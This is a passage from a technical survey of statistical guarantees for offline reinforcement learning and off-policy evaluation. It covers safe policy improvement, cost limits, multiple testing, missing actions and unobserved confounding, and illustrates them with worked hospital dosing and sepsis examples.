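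In *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) derive a guarantee from how few data points a design depends on. The data are recorded disturbances, such as noise acting on a system. The procedure designs a controller from a small subset of them and checks it on the rest. If the controller fails the requirement on any of these, the procedure adds the disturbance with the worst result to the subset and designs again. It stops when the controller meets the requirement on every disturbance outside the subset. If the final subset is small, most of the data have in effect served as a test set.

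The simplest bound of this kind comes from counting the possible subsets. Suppose the procedure stops with a subset of 5 out of 1,000 disturbances. A controller that fails on at least a share ε of all disturbances would meet the requirement on the other 995 with probability at most (1 − ε)^995. The analyst must allow for all of the roughly 8 × 10^12 subsets of five, and for subsets of other sizes. With δ = 0.05, this gives a failure rate of at most 3.9%. A separate test set of 200 disturbances with no failures would give 1.5%, but would leave the controller only 800 to learn from. Paccagnan and colleagues use a sharper result, and report that in many of their applications both the controllers and the guarantees were better than those of common methods.

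Pick-to-Learn doesn't transfer directly to logged decisions. It has to score every new controller on every disturbance, which is possible when a model shows how the system would have responded. A logged episode records only what happened after the behavior policy's actions, so if the new policy would have given a different dose, the log doesn't contain the result. For sequences of decisions with unknown dynamics, splitting the log remains the most practical choice, with fixed-order testing when the candidates have an obvious order.

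### Trying again after a refusal

If the test returns No Solution Found and an organization adjusts the candidate and submits it again, the new attempt has its own chance of error. If every candidate is unsafe and has a 5% chance of passing on fresh test data, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds half after 14 attempts, and an organization that keeps trying until one passes will eventually certify an unsafe policy.

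*High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes a repeated version of its method, which collects new episodes, searches for a candidate policy, tests it, and starts again. The paper claimed that the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 50% after ten rounds and reaches 100% after 20, so it no longer guarantees anything. Thomas notes that kδ may be too pessimistic. If the rounds were independent, the bound for ten rounds would be 40%, but they share training data, and he leaves open whether the 40% bound still holds.

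In that repeated version, the test set is emptied only when a candidate passes. After a refusal, the next candidate is tested on the same episodes plus some new ones. The bound of kδ still holds despite this reuse if the analyst learns nothing from the test except that the candidate was refused. She can then write down in advance what she will submit after one refusal, after two, and so on. Since the process stops at the first pass, these k candidates are the only ones she could submit, and the union bound covers them.

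The argument fails if she sees more than the refusal. Suppose she learns that the upper bound was 0.053 against a limit of 0.05, or which test episodes ended in harm. She can then steer the next candidate away from the actions in those episodes, and it will look safer on this log whether or not it is. Her submissions now depend on the details of the test data, so the number of possible candidates is much larger than k.

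For their experiments with repeated rounds, Thomas and colleagues used a variant that never empties the test set and also uses the test episodes to choose later candidates. They acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee, but expect the effect to be small compared with the slack in the exact bound. That may be true when the bound is very loose, but it is less reassuring with a t-test or a bootstrap, which have little slack.

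An analyst who expects to make several attempts can give attempt number k an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), so that the total is at most δ however many attempts there are. The error probability is then 0.025 for the first attempt and about 0.00045 for the tenth. In the running example at T = 5, the tenth test needs about 22,200 test episodes instead of 9,800. Collecting a new test set for each attempt limits the error probability of that attempt to 5%, but not that of the whole series. The betting bounds don't solve this either. They let an analyst keep checking one policy as data arrive, but each new candidate policy is a new hypothesis.

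A certificate issued to the tenth candidate policy tested looks the same as one issued on the first attempt, so a reader needs to know how many candidates failed before it, including those from other teams that used the same test data.

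## Improving on the current policy without raising cost

Most logs come from the policy already in use, and the question is usually whether a new one would be better. Safe policy improvement means finding a new policy that, with high probability, does at least as well as the current one. When harm is also at stake, the new policy π should earn no less reward and incur no more cost than the current policy π_b:

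Pr( J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_b) − ζ and J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_b) + ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here J_R is the expected reward and ζ is a small loss the user is willing to accept. The current policy always meets both conditions, so a procedure that finds nothing better can return it.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) states this guarantee for any number of rewards and costs. Each condition must hold separately, because in a weighted sum a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. With equal weights, a policy that raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points and the injury rate by five would count as an improvement.

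### Dividing δ between reward and cost

The simplest way to get a joint guarantee is to use the union bound and give each of the K conditions an error probability of δ/K. With δ = 0.05, reward and cost get 0.025 each, and the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 19% more episodes than it does for one condition. With five conditions, it needs about 44% more than for one. The error probabilities don't have to be equal, so a user who worries more about harm can give the cost bound a smaller one.

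An analyst doesn't need to divide δ between the tests if she fixes a single policy in advance and returns it only if it passes every test. If that policy's cost is too high, she returns it only when the cost test errs, which happens with probability at most δ whatever the reward test shows. The 15% given earlier for three hazards is the worst case for an algorithm known only to meet three separate guarantees. The analyst does need to divide δ if she wants to report both bounds and have them hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

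One of Satija and colleagues' two methods uses importance sampling. It mixes an optimized policy with π_b in ten proportions, tests each mixture on held-out episodes using K bounds, each at δ/K, and returns the best mixture that passes every test. Their proof covers the K conditions but treats the mixture as fixed, so trying ten mixtures reintroduces the multiple comparisons problem. Testing the mixtures in a fixed order, starting with the one nearest to π_b, would solve this problem. The method also compares each bound with the logged average for π_b as if that average were exact.

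Bounding the difference directly removes the second flaw. The average of (w_i − 1)C_i over the log is an unbiased estimate of J_C(π_e) − J_C(π_b). In the running example at T = 5, both policies have a cost of 0.02, and certifying that the target's cost is at most 0.01 higher takes about 42,000 episodes. If the target picks action A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, it takes about 2,800, because the weights are close to 1 and random variation in the log affects both cost estimates almost equally.

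### Copying the current policy where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) avoids importance weights by limiting which decisions the new policy may change. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe it for problems with finitely many states and actions:

1. Count how often the log contains each action in each state.
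2. Fit a model of the environment from the logged shares of next states and the average rewards.
3. Mark every state and action with fewer than N_min records.
4. Give each marked action the same probability as the current policy does.
5. In each state, give the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest predicted reward to go. Update the predictions and repeat until the policy stops changing.

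Suppose a hospital sends arriving patients to a ward or a clinic, where a doctor gives them drug A or drug B. The three states are arrival, ward and clinic, and the log covers 1,000 patients.

| State | Action | Current probability | Records | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Send to ward | 0.90 | 900 | |
| Arrival | Send to clinic | 0.10 | 100 | |
| Ward | Drug A | 0.50 | 450 | 60% |
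| Ward | Drug B | 0.50 | 450 | 70% |
| Clinic | Drug A | 0.98 | 98 | 50% |
| Clinic | Drug B | 0.02 | 2 | 100% |

Under the current policy, 63.6% of the logged patients recovered. Optimizing with the fitted model produces a policy that sends everyone to the clinic for drug B, and the model predicts that all of them will recover. If drug B's true recovery rate at the clinic is 30%, the new policy cures fewer than half as many patients as the current one.

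With N_min = 50, SPIBB marks only drug B at the clinic and keeps its probability at 0.02. The clinic's predicted recovery rate is then 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. On the ward, SPIBB gives drug B all the probability, for a predicted rate of 0.70, so the new policy sends everyone to the ward on arrival. Two records are far too few to estimate drug B's recovery rate at the clinic, but the 100 clinic visits give a decent estimate of the rate under the current mix of drugs there. The analyst can use all 100 visits because SPIBB copies that mix.

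### What the theorem guarantees

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's reward is at least J_R(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N_min) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ) − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b)]

V_max is the largest possible total reward and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the factor 2^S appears because the estimated probabilities must be accurate for every set of next states. The last bracket is the gain that the fitted model predicts, and it reduces the allowed loss. An earlier result required at least N_min records of every state and action, while SPIBB requires them only where the policy changes.

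For a given V_max, the margin grows in proportion to the effective horizon, instead of exponentially as with importance weights. Laroche and colleagues call their bounds Bayesian, meaning the probability is over possible environments given the log. But the proof uses a concentration inequality, where the probability is over the draw of the log, as in the certificates defined earlier.

The margin is very wide in practice. In the hospital example, with V_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1/(1 − γ) set to 2, the number of decisions, the first term is 4.4, although a recovery rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing this term below the predicted gain of 0.064 would take about 236,000 records of each action that the policy changes.

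Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB 100,000 times on a five-by-five grid where the current policy scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6, and looked at the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary optimization of the fitted model improved the average score but often produced terrible policies, sometimes even with very large logs. This happened because the current policy takes some actions so rarely that the log has only one or two records of them. SPIBB's worst runs scored at least as well as the current policy, except when N_min was low and the log had only ten episodes. With N_min = 20 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's first term is about 128 on this grid, while the largest possible reward is 1, so the evidence for SPIBB's safety here comes from the simulations, not the theorem.

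The split-and-test method with importance sampling was also nearly safe on this grid, but Laroche and colleagues report it at its best setting, δ = 0.9, which allows the test to be wrong up to nine times in ten.

SPIBB's proof also assumes that the current policy produced the log and that the analyst knows its action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the method to estimated probabilities. When a random policy rather than the current policy collected the data, SPIBB did better than the alternatives, but it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer episodes and N_min of 10 or less.

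### Adding a limit on cost

SPIBB optimizes a single quantity, so even if drug B harms 4% of ward patients and drug A harms 2%, it moves every ward patient to drug B. This raises the ward's harm rate from 3% to 4%.

Satija and colleagues' second method adds conditions to a softer version of SPIBB from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). Instead of a threshold, each state has a budget ε for departing from the current policy:

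Σ_a e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) bounds the model's error for state s and action a, and shrinks as records accumulate. In the hospital example it is about √(15.1/n) for n records. With ε = 0.1, the policy can shift 27 percentage points from drug A to drug B on the ward, but only 3 at the clinic.

The method also requires that, in every state, the model predict no loss on any objective if the new policy makes one decision there and the current policy makes the rest. On the ward, avoiding a loss on recovery means giving drug B at least half the time, and avoiding a loss on harm means giving it at most half the time, so the policy stays the same. The rule also forbids accepting more harm in one state in return for less in another, even if total harm would fall.

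All the objectives share one model of the transitions, so adding a cost uses very little of δ. But under the resulting guarantee, each objective can fall by up to εV_max/(1 − γ), however long the log is. Satija and colleagues' simulations used γ = 0.99 and fixed ε at values of 0.01 or more, so the allowed loss was at least V_max.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that the soft algorithms are not provably safe as claimed. They propose corrected versions, but find that even those need huge amounts of data before the bounds are useful. Satija and colleagues' proof applies a theorem from the soft version's paper to each objective, so anyone who wants to use the proof as a certificate should recheck it first.

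### Simulated and clinical tests

Satija and colleagues generated 100 ten-by-ten grids where each cell was a pit with probability 0.3. The agent earned a reward for reaching the goal quickly and incurred a cost for every action in a pit. The current policy was a mix of the optimal policy and a random one. The logs had 10 to 2,000 episodes, and δ was 0.1. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the new policy did worse than the current one on either reward or cost.

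Optimizing a weighted sum of the objectives failed often, even with the largest logs. Satija and colleagues' two methods kept the failure rate below 10%, although the model-based method's rate rose with ε. After tuning, the model-based method improved on the current policy more than the importance-sampling method did with the same data. But they tuned ε by testing values in the true environment of one grid and discarding those that violated the conditions, which an analyst with only a log can't do. The importance-sampling method used t-tests because the truncated bound was too cautious. With more than 17 objectives, both methods mostly returned the current policy.

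The clinical test used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model's states were 750 groups of similar patient conditions, and its actions were 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The cost was 10 for each treatment decision with fewer than ten records in the training data. The table shows doubly robust estimates on held-out patients.

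| Policy | Survival reward | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only, unconstrained | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only, model-based method | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Survival only, importance-sampling method | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, model-based method | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The unconstrained policy doubled the cost, and the constrained methods barely changed anything. The importance-sampling method probably returned the clinicians' own policy, since its score of 65.95 is also the score Satija and colleagues report for the clinicians on a test set. With equal weights, even the unconstrained policy met both conditions.

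The constraints made the recommended treatment less aggressive. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The unconstrained policy recommended them in 562 of these states, and the model-based method with equal weights did so in 93.

None of these policies has a certificate. Satija and colleagues set δ to 1 for the model-based method in this test, which removes the guarantee, and they say the policies are not ready for use in intensive care. The survival estimates are also hard to believe, because a reward of 97.7 would mean that only 1% to 2% of patients die, compared with 14% in the records.

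### Learning under an absolute limit

Other offline learners aim for a fixed cost limit d. A common approach is to combine reward and cost into one score,

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and adjust the price λ, raising it when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Le and colleagues alternate in this way between improving the policy, estimating its cost by fitted Q evaluation and updating the price.

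*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a procedure of this type converges to a minimax solution, where changing only the policy can't raise the score and changing only the penalty on cost can't lower it. This limits the search error, but not the error from estimating cost on a finite log. The solution can also be a random mix of policies. An equal mix of two policies with costs of 0.01 and 0.09 meets a limit of 0.05 on average, even though the second policy is far above it.

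Le and colleagues bound the statistical error for both the main objective and the constraints. Satija and colleagues object that the bound depends on β, the mismatch between the log and the states that policies could reach, which nobody can check in practice and can be infinite. On their grids, Le and colleagues' method failed often with small logs at every setting they tried, even after the search had converged. However, they counted failures relative to the current policy, not an absolute limit.

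Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022, *COptiDICE*) estimate the density ratios of the best policy and constrain an upper bound on cost, rather than the cost estimate itself, to make the policy conservative. They say that errors in off-policy evaluation make it hard to guarantee that a policy meets its limit, but an analyst can still use any of these learners to propose a candidate for a safety test.

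### Robots with unfamiliar teammates

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies such a test to a robot that has to work with others it has never met. In the paper's example, the analyst controls one of several robots carrying packages in a warehouse. Some of the others are cautious and some are reckless. She has a log, a list of candidate policies and a list of the types the other robots might be.

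The method uses one part of the log to fit a model of the environment and find each teammate's most likely type. It uses the other part to compute doubly robust estimates for each candidate policy and a bound for each constraint j with error probability δ_j/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of candidates. It returns the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that pass every constraint, or No Solution Found if none pass.

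The importance weights include only the controlled robot's actions, because the teammates' action probabilities cancel. This requires teammates to act independently of the controlled robot's choice and to behave the same way after deployment as in the log. If a cautious teammate starts braking more because the controlled robot now drives faster, the certificate no longer holds. An error in the teammates' types only widens the bound, because the doubly robust estimate stays unbiased when the logging probabilities are known.

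Zorzi and colleagues use the truncated bound, which needs nonnegative values, so they add a constant to each estimate. For 20 steps with rewards of at most 1 and values of at most 20, the constant is 820. The cutoff must be about as large, which adds roughly 0.7 to the margin even with 10,000 episodes and one candidate. They report that the method consistently found reliable policies and needed less data than standard alternatives.

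### When the current policy is a poor guide

Suppose the cost limit is 0.05 and the current policy's cost is 0.08, so a new policy could improve on the current one and still break the limit. Satija and colleagues point out that SPIBB's bound can also be used to enforce an absolute limit, since the true reduction in cost is at least the predicted reduction minus a margin. With a margin of 0.01, the predicted reduction must be at least 0.04, plus an allowance for error in the estimate of the current policy's cost. If it is smaller, the result is No Solution Found, and falling back on the current policy would mean continuing to break the limit.

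SPIBB also preserves the current policy's rare mistakes. If drug B at the clinic harms half of the 2% of patients who get it, and drug A harms 1% of the rest, drug B causes about half of the harm, yet SPIBB keeps prescribing it at the same rate. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that may use an action with few records less often than the current policy does, but never more. It did better in most of their tests and was even safer, but it has no proven guarantee, because the dropped action may be better than its few records suggest. That possibility matters only when comparing the new policy with the current one. To meet an absolute limit, the analyst needs to know the cost of the remaining actions, which have enough records, so dropping the rare action is the cautious choice.

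The other difficult case is when reward can rise only where there is little data. If drug B at the clinic really did cure everyone, the best policy would give it to every patient, but two records aren't enough to justify that. Steier notes that when the log doesn't cover the states the better policy would visit, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions, and he recommends waiting for more data.

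Deploying SPIBB's policy doesn't provide those data. In the example, it sends everyone to the ward, so the next log has no clinic patients. Even under the original policy, it would take about 25,000 patients to get 50 records of drug B at the clinic. Collecting them faster requires deliberately trying the drug more often and accepting the risk.

Deleting rare actions from the data can also make the learned policy worse. When Satija and colleagues removed all sepsis treatments with fewer than 100 records before training, the unconstrained learner's estimated survival reward fell to 11.3, compared with 66.0 for the clinicians. Keeping those treatments in the data and assigning them a cost gave 86.8.

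### Drift under a relative limit

Satija and colleagues see a relative limit as an advantage over constrained Markov decision processes, which assume someone knows the right limit in advance.

The drawback appears when an organization updates its policy repeatedly, because each certificate allows the cost to rise by up to ζ above that of the policy then in use. With ζ = 0.01, ten updates could take the cost from 0.02 to 0.12 even if every certificate were correct. The organization can prevent this by comparing every new policy's cost with that of the first policy, which in effect turns the relative limit into an absolute one.

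## Unknown action probabilities, unlogged actions and hidden causes

A certificate assumes that the behavior policy's action probabilities are known, that the behavior policy had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same situation, and that no unrecorded factor affected both the choice of action and the cost. All three assumptions can fail in records of human decisions, and they fail in some automated systems too.

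### Estimating the behavior policy

A program that picks actions at random can record the probability of each pick, but a doctor can't, so the analyst has to estimate the behavior policy from the log. If there are few states, she can estimate an action's probability in a state as the share of that state's records that contain the action. If there are many, she fits a model that predicts the action from the state.

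Estimated action probabilities can give a more accurate cost estimate than the true ones. In a one-decision version of the running example, the behavior policy picks A with probability 0.5, but a log of 10,000 decisions happens to contain 5,100 As. Weights based on the true probabilities, 1.8 and 0.2, average 1.016 over this log, so the estimate counts decisions with action A too heavily. Weights based on the logged shares are 0.9/0.51 = 1.76 and 0.1/0.49 = 0.20, and they average exactly 1. The estimate becomes 0.9 times the average cost after A plus 0.1 times the average cost after B, so the surplus of As no longer skews it.

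For a rare cost the gain is tiny. In this example the variance falls by less than 1%. The variance of the estimate built on the maximum cost minus the cost falls about twentyfold, because most of that estimate's noise comes from the average weight.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) tested the idea on sequences of decisions. On a four-by-four grid, using estimated probabilities lowered the error of ordinary, weighted and weighted doubly robust estimates. The improvement depended on estimating the probabilities from the same log used to evaluate the target policy. When data were scarce, probabilities estimated from a separate log gave a larger error than the true ones. On two simulated robots, with neural networks modeling the behavior policy, the error fell clearly for one but not significantly for the other.

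Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain the gain from using estimated probabilities in the weights, which has much the same effect as adding a doubly robust correction. In large samples, the variance falls further if the estimated probabilities also depend on earlier states and actions, even when the behavior policy did not depend on them.

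None of this preserves the exact guarantee. If the analyst estimates the probabilities from the same log, each weight depends on every logged action, so the weighted costs lose the independence that the exact bounds require. The estimate is also biased. Zhou and colleagues bound the bias by a term that shrinks faster than the standard error as the log grows. But the term also grows with the horizon T as K^(2T), where K is a limit on the one-step ratio. In the running example K is at least 1.8, so going from 5 decisions to 20 multiplies the term by at least 45 million.

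The direction of the error also matters. While training one of their neural networks, Hanna and colleagues saw estimates that were too high at first and too low once the network fitted the log closely. A model that overfits gives the logged actions probabilities that are too high, which makes the weights, and so the estimated cost, too small.

Estimating the probabilities from a separate log restores independence, but the weighted costs still have the wrong mean. Suppose the analyst has 2,500 separate records of a decision and estimates the probability of A as 0.51 when it is really 0.5, a typical error for that many records. The average weight per step falls from 1 to 0.984. Over 20 steps it falls to 0.73, so a policy with a true cost of 0.06 appears to cost 0.044, and more evaluation data does not correct this. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves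 that such a bias can grow exponentially with the horizon.

An analyst with few states can recover an exact bound by dividing by a lower confidence limit on each action probability instead of the estimate. The weights are then at least as large as the true ones, except with a small probability that she subtracts from δ. With 2,500 records and half of δ set aside for this, the lower limit for an action with a logged share of 0.5 is about 0.47. Using that value raises the estimated cost by up to 36% at T = 5, from 0.02 to 0.027. At T = 20 it multiplies the estimate by up to 3.4, to 0.068, which is over the cost limit before she adds any margin for the costs themselves.

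### Actions the log does not contain

Ordinary reweighting assigns zero cost to any action that the behavior policy never takes. Suppose the logged calculator gave either 4 or 6 units of insulin, each half the time. The target policy gives 4 units to 40% of patients, 6 units to 30% and 8 units to the other 30%. The probability of harm is 0.01 after 4 units, 0.02 after 6 units and 0.2 after 8 units, so the target policy's cost is 0.07. The table shows the results of different ways of handling the missing dose when the log is very large.

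| Treatment of 8 units | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reweighting: no harm | 0.010 |
| Self-normalized: same harm as the reweighted logged doses | 0.014 |
| Straight line through the logged doses: harm of 0.03 | 0.019 |
| Worst case: harm every time | 0.310 |
| Truth | 0.070 |

The policy fails certification at a cost limit of 0.05 only in the worst case. Thomas and colleagues show that missing actions can only lower the expected value of a weighted return, so their lower bounds on reward stay valid. The same inequality invalidates an upper bound on cost.

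*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the average weight plus the target policy's probability of taking unlogged actions equals 1 in expectation. In the example the average weight is 0.7, so the target policy takes unlogged actions in 30% of its decisions. The bound on the maximum cost minus the cost, 1 − C, implicitly uses this fact, because 1 minus the average of w(1 − C) equals the ordinary estimate plus the missing weight, here 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.31.

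If the analyst knows which actions were impossible in each state, she can get the same protection with less noise. Let u(s) be the target policy's probability of choosing an action in state s that the behavior policy never takes there, and let C_max be the largest possible total cost. For one episode she computes

wC + C_max × [u(s_1) + ρ_1 u(s_2) + … + ρ_1…ρ_{T−1} u(s_T)]

The expected value of the bracket is the probability that the target policy leaves the log's support at some step, so the expected value of the whole expression is at least J_C(π_e). When no actions are missing, every u is zero and the expression reduces to the ordinary weighted cost, without the extra noise of the other repair. An action that never appears in a few dozen records may be rare rather than impossible, but treating it as impossible errs on the side of caution. The analyst should use separate data to decide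 which actions to treat as impossible.

A worst-case bound can certify only a policy that rarely takes actions missing from the log. In the insulin example, even with unlimited logged data, a policy could be certified only if it gave 8 units to at most about 3.6% of patients. Analysts whose policy takes unlogged actions more often have several options, each of which either replaces the guarantee with an assumption or changes the policy.

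Restricting actions means setting the probability of every unlogged action to zero and rescaling the rest. The guarantee then holds for the restricted policy, but the system must check which actions the old behavior policy allows before every decision. A looser restriction caps the share of unlogged actions at some κ, which Sachdeva and colleagues enforce through the average weight. This requires only the logged probabilities from the old policy, but a certificate would still have to add κC_max to the cost.

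One way to fill in the missing costs is to extrapolate from the recorded ones with a model. The doubly robust estimate does this automatically, because there are no data on unlogged actions to correct the model's predictions. The straight line in the table is such a model, and it predicts 0.03 where the true value is 0.2.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared these remedies on an image dataset and a credit-card transaction dataset, hiding a growing share of the actions from the learner. Capping the share of unlogged actions and using the doubly robust estimate worked best. Removing unlogged actions worked poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. When they gave the model fewer input features, the doubly robust method performed worse, while the capped policies were unaffected.

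They also found that shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 badly damaged learning by plain reweighting. The shift should change nothing, since it subtracts the same amount from every outcome, but it turned the 0 given to unlogged actions from the worst possible reward into the best. The same problem arises with a cost limit, because 0 is the lowest possible cost. In their illustration, even with unlimited data, a policy with an average cost of 0.7 can look as good as one with an average cost of 0.1 if at least 60% of the costlier policy's actions are missing from the log.

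Assumptions weaker than a full model give bounds between the extremes. *DOLCE* (2025) describes work that bounds a policy's value when actions are missing, sometimes by assuming that outcomes change smoothly. If the analyst assumes that two more units raise the probability of harm by at most 0.1, then 8 units harm at most 12% of patients and the policy's cost is at most 0.046. The true increase is 0.18, so the policy would wrongly pass, and nothing in the log could contradict the assumption.

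A limit relative to a baseline can sometimes be certified even when the log lacks some actions. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) compares two policies for choosing tools, using logs from a third. Wherever the two agree, the unknown value of their shared choice cancels from the difference. Where they disagree and the log lacks either action, the paper keeps the baseline's choice. The difference can then be estimated even when neither policy's absolute value can. In the clinic, if an old log lacks 8-unit doses but the present calculator and the new one give them to the same patients, a certificate that the new one is no worse can still be valid. The same evidence cannot support a certificate that its cost is below 0.05.

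### Logs without randomness

Many systems always take the same action in the same state. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) gives the example of online advertising auctions, where the highest bidder wins with probability 1. The log of such a system gives information only about decisions where the target policy picks the logged action. Suppose the behavior policy in the running example always picks A. The target policy matches it for a whole episode with probability 0.9^T, which is 59% at T = 5 and 12% at T = 20. The worst-case cost is therefore above 0.41 at T = 5 and above 0.88 at T = 20, however many episodes the log holds.

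*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that show each user a ranked list of items. In its example, three items can be ranked in six ways. The old policy always shows the same ranking, which the new policy shows only a tenth of the time, so ordinary reweighting misses the other nine-tenths. The proposed method instead uses the randomness in users' clicks. Users would click the third item with probability 0.48 under the new policy, compared with 0.2 under the old one, so the estimate gives each logged click on that item a weight of 0.48/0.2 = 2.4.

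This method is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, and if what follows a click depends only on the item clicked, not on the rest of the list. It therefore can't evaluate an item that the old system never showed. The analyst usually has to estimate the click probabilities as well, and errors in their ratios bias the result. Tanaka and colleagues report that the method has much lower bias than existing methods on synthetic and real data.

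*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) tries to handle the harder case of new actions, as well as logs with no randomness. It uses data from other domains and assumes the reward decomposes in a particular way. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

Making the behavior policy slightly random when collecting the next log helps more than any of these corrections. In the earlier single-decision example, if the behavior policy always picks A and the target policy picks B 10% of the time, the target's worst-case cost is at least 0.118. If the behavior policy had picked B 1% of the time, 10,000 decisions would typically give an empirical Bernstein bound of 0.034, which is below the cost limit. The largest importance weight would be 10 for one decision but 100,000 for five, so adding randomness works far better for short episodes.

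Someone has to choose in advance which actions get that small probability. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), if the future target policy is unknown, only a behavior policy that gives every action some chance can ensure support. If nothing is known about the rewards either, choosing actions uniformly at random minimizes the worst-case error. The paper also notes that uniform sampling takes undesirable actions and can still give very noisy estimates. For insulin, most doses in the uniform range would be dangerous.

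### Continuous doses

When doses can take any value, a logged dose almost never equals the target policy's dose exactly. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, count the patients whose dose came close. For one decision per patient, their estimate is the average of

K((a* − a)/h) × C / (h × Q)

Here a is the logged dose, a* is the dose the target policy would have given, and Q is the probability density of the logged dose. K is a function that is largest at zero, and the bandwidth h sets how close a must be to a* to get substantial weight. With the simplest K, patients whose logged dose is within h units of the target dose get equal weight before the correction for Q, and all others get zero weight.

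A wide window averages over doses that the target policy would not give, while a narrow one includes few patients. Kallus and Zhou show that the bias scales as h² and the variance as 1/(nh), where h is the window's width and n is the number of patients, so the best width shrinks as n^(−1/5). With 32 times as much data, the best window would be half as wide and the typical error would fall to a quarter of its size. The result requires enough logged doses near the target dose, an outcome that varies smoothly with the dose, and no hidden causes.

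Smoothness is the doubtful condition when the outcome is harm, because the probability of harm can jump at a threshold dose. Suppose it is 0.01 up to 10 units and 0.07 above that, and the target policy gives 10.2 units. With h = 2, the window runs from 8.2 to 12.2 units and the estimate averages 0.043, which is below the limit of 0.05 although the true probability is 0.07. Near the edge of the permitted range, the window also covers doses that nobody received, and these count as harmless unless the analyst rescales K, as Kallus and Zhou recommend.

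For an exact certificate, the analyst needs a limit L on how fast the probability of harm can change per unit of dose. With the simplest K, the bias is then at most Lh/2, which she can add to the bound. Alternatively, she can change the policy. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) observes that this kind of smoothing can amount to evaluating the target policy with random noise added to its dose. If the clinic is willing to deploy the noisy policy, the estimate has no smoothing bias, because it is an estimate for the policy the clinic will use.

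### Hidden causes

Suppose half of all patients are frail, but nobody records it. A strong dose harms 1% of robust patients and 11% of frail ones. Clinicians can see who is frail and give the strong dose to 90% of robust patients and 10% of frail patients. The target policy gives it to everyone.

In the log, half of the patients get the strong dose, and 90% of those are robust. The harm rate among patients who get the strong dose is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02. The records don't include robustness, so the analyst correctly sets the probability of a strong dose at 0.5 for every patient, gives each recipient a weight of 2, and estimates the target policy's cost as 0.02. The true cost is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.06, because half of all patients are robust. With 10,000 patients the empirical Bernstein bound is typically 0.027, so the policy passes a limit of 0.05. With a million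 patients the bound falls to about 0.02, even further below the true cost.

No test on this log can detect the error. If there were no frail patients and the strong dose harmed 2% of everyone, the recipients' records would look the same, and the certificate would be correct.

Randomizing actions removes the problem of hidden causes, because a hidden cause can't influence a random choice. Automating decisions isn't enough. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that even automated policies in technology companies depend on unlogged features. Their main example is sepsis. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, and an undiagnosed heart condition can both delay antibiotics and make death more likely. A comparison of early and late antibiotics would then overstate the benefit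 of early treatment, because the patients treated early would tend to have healthier hearts.

The analyst can still bound the target policy's cost without any assumption about the hidden cause. In the log, 1% of all patients received the strong dose and came to harm, and half of all patients did not receive it. If all the patients in that half would have come to harm if they had received it, the target policy's cost would be 0.51. Namkoong and colleagues remark that bounds of this kind, due to Manski, are usually too wide to show whether one action is better than another.

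They are still useful for a policy that changes few decisions. Suppose the new policy lets the clinician decide first and overrides the decision for 3% of patients. Everyone else gets the same dose as before, so if the cost is 1 for a harmed patient and 0 otherwise, the average cost can rise by at most 0.03, even if clinicians act on information they don't record.

### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

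A sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how much the hidden cause can influence decisions and computes the highest cost consistent with that limit. A common model, due to Rosenbaum, assumes that the odds of getting the treatment differ by at most a factor Γ between two patients with identical records. The odds are the probability of getting the treatment divided by the probability of not getting it. Γ = 1 means that no hidden cause affects the decisions.

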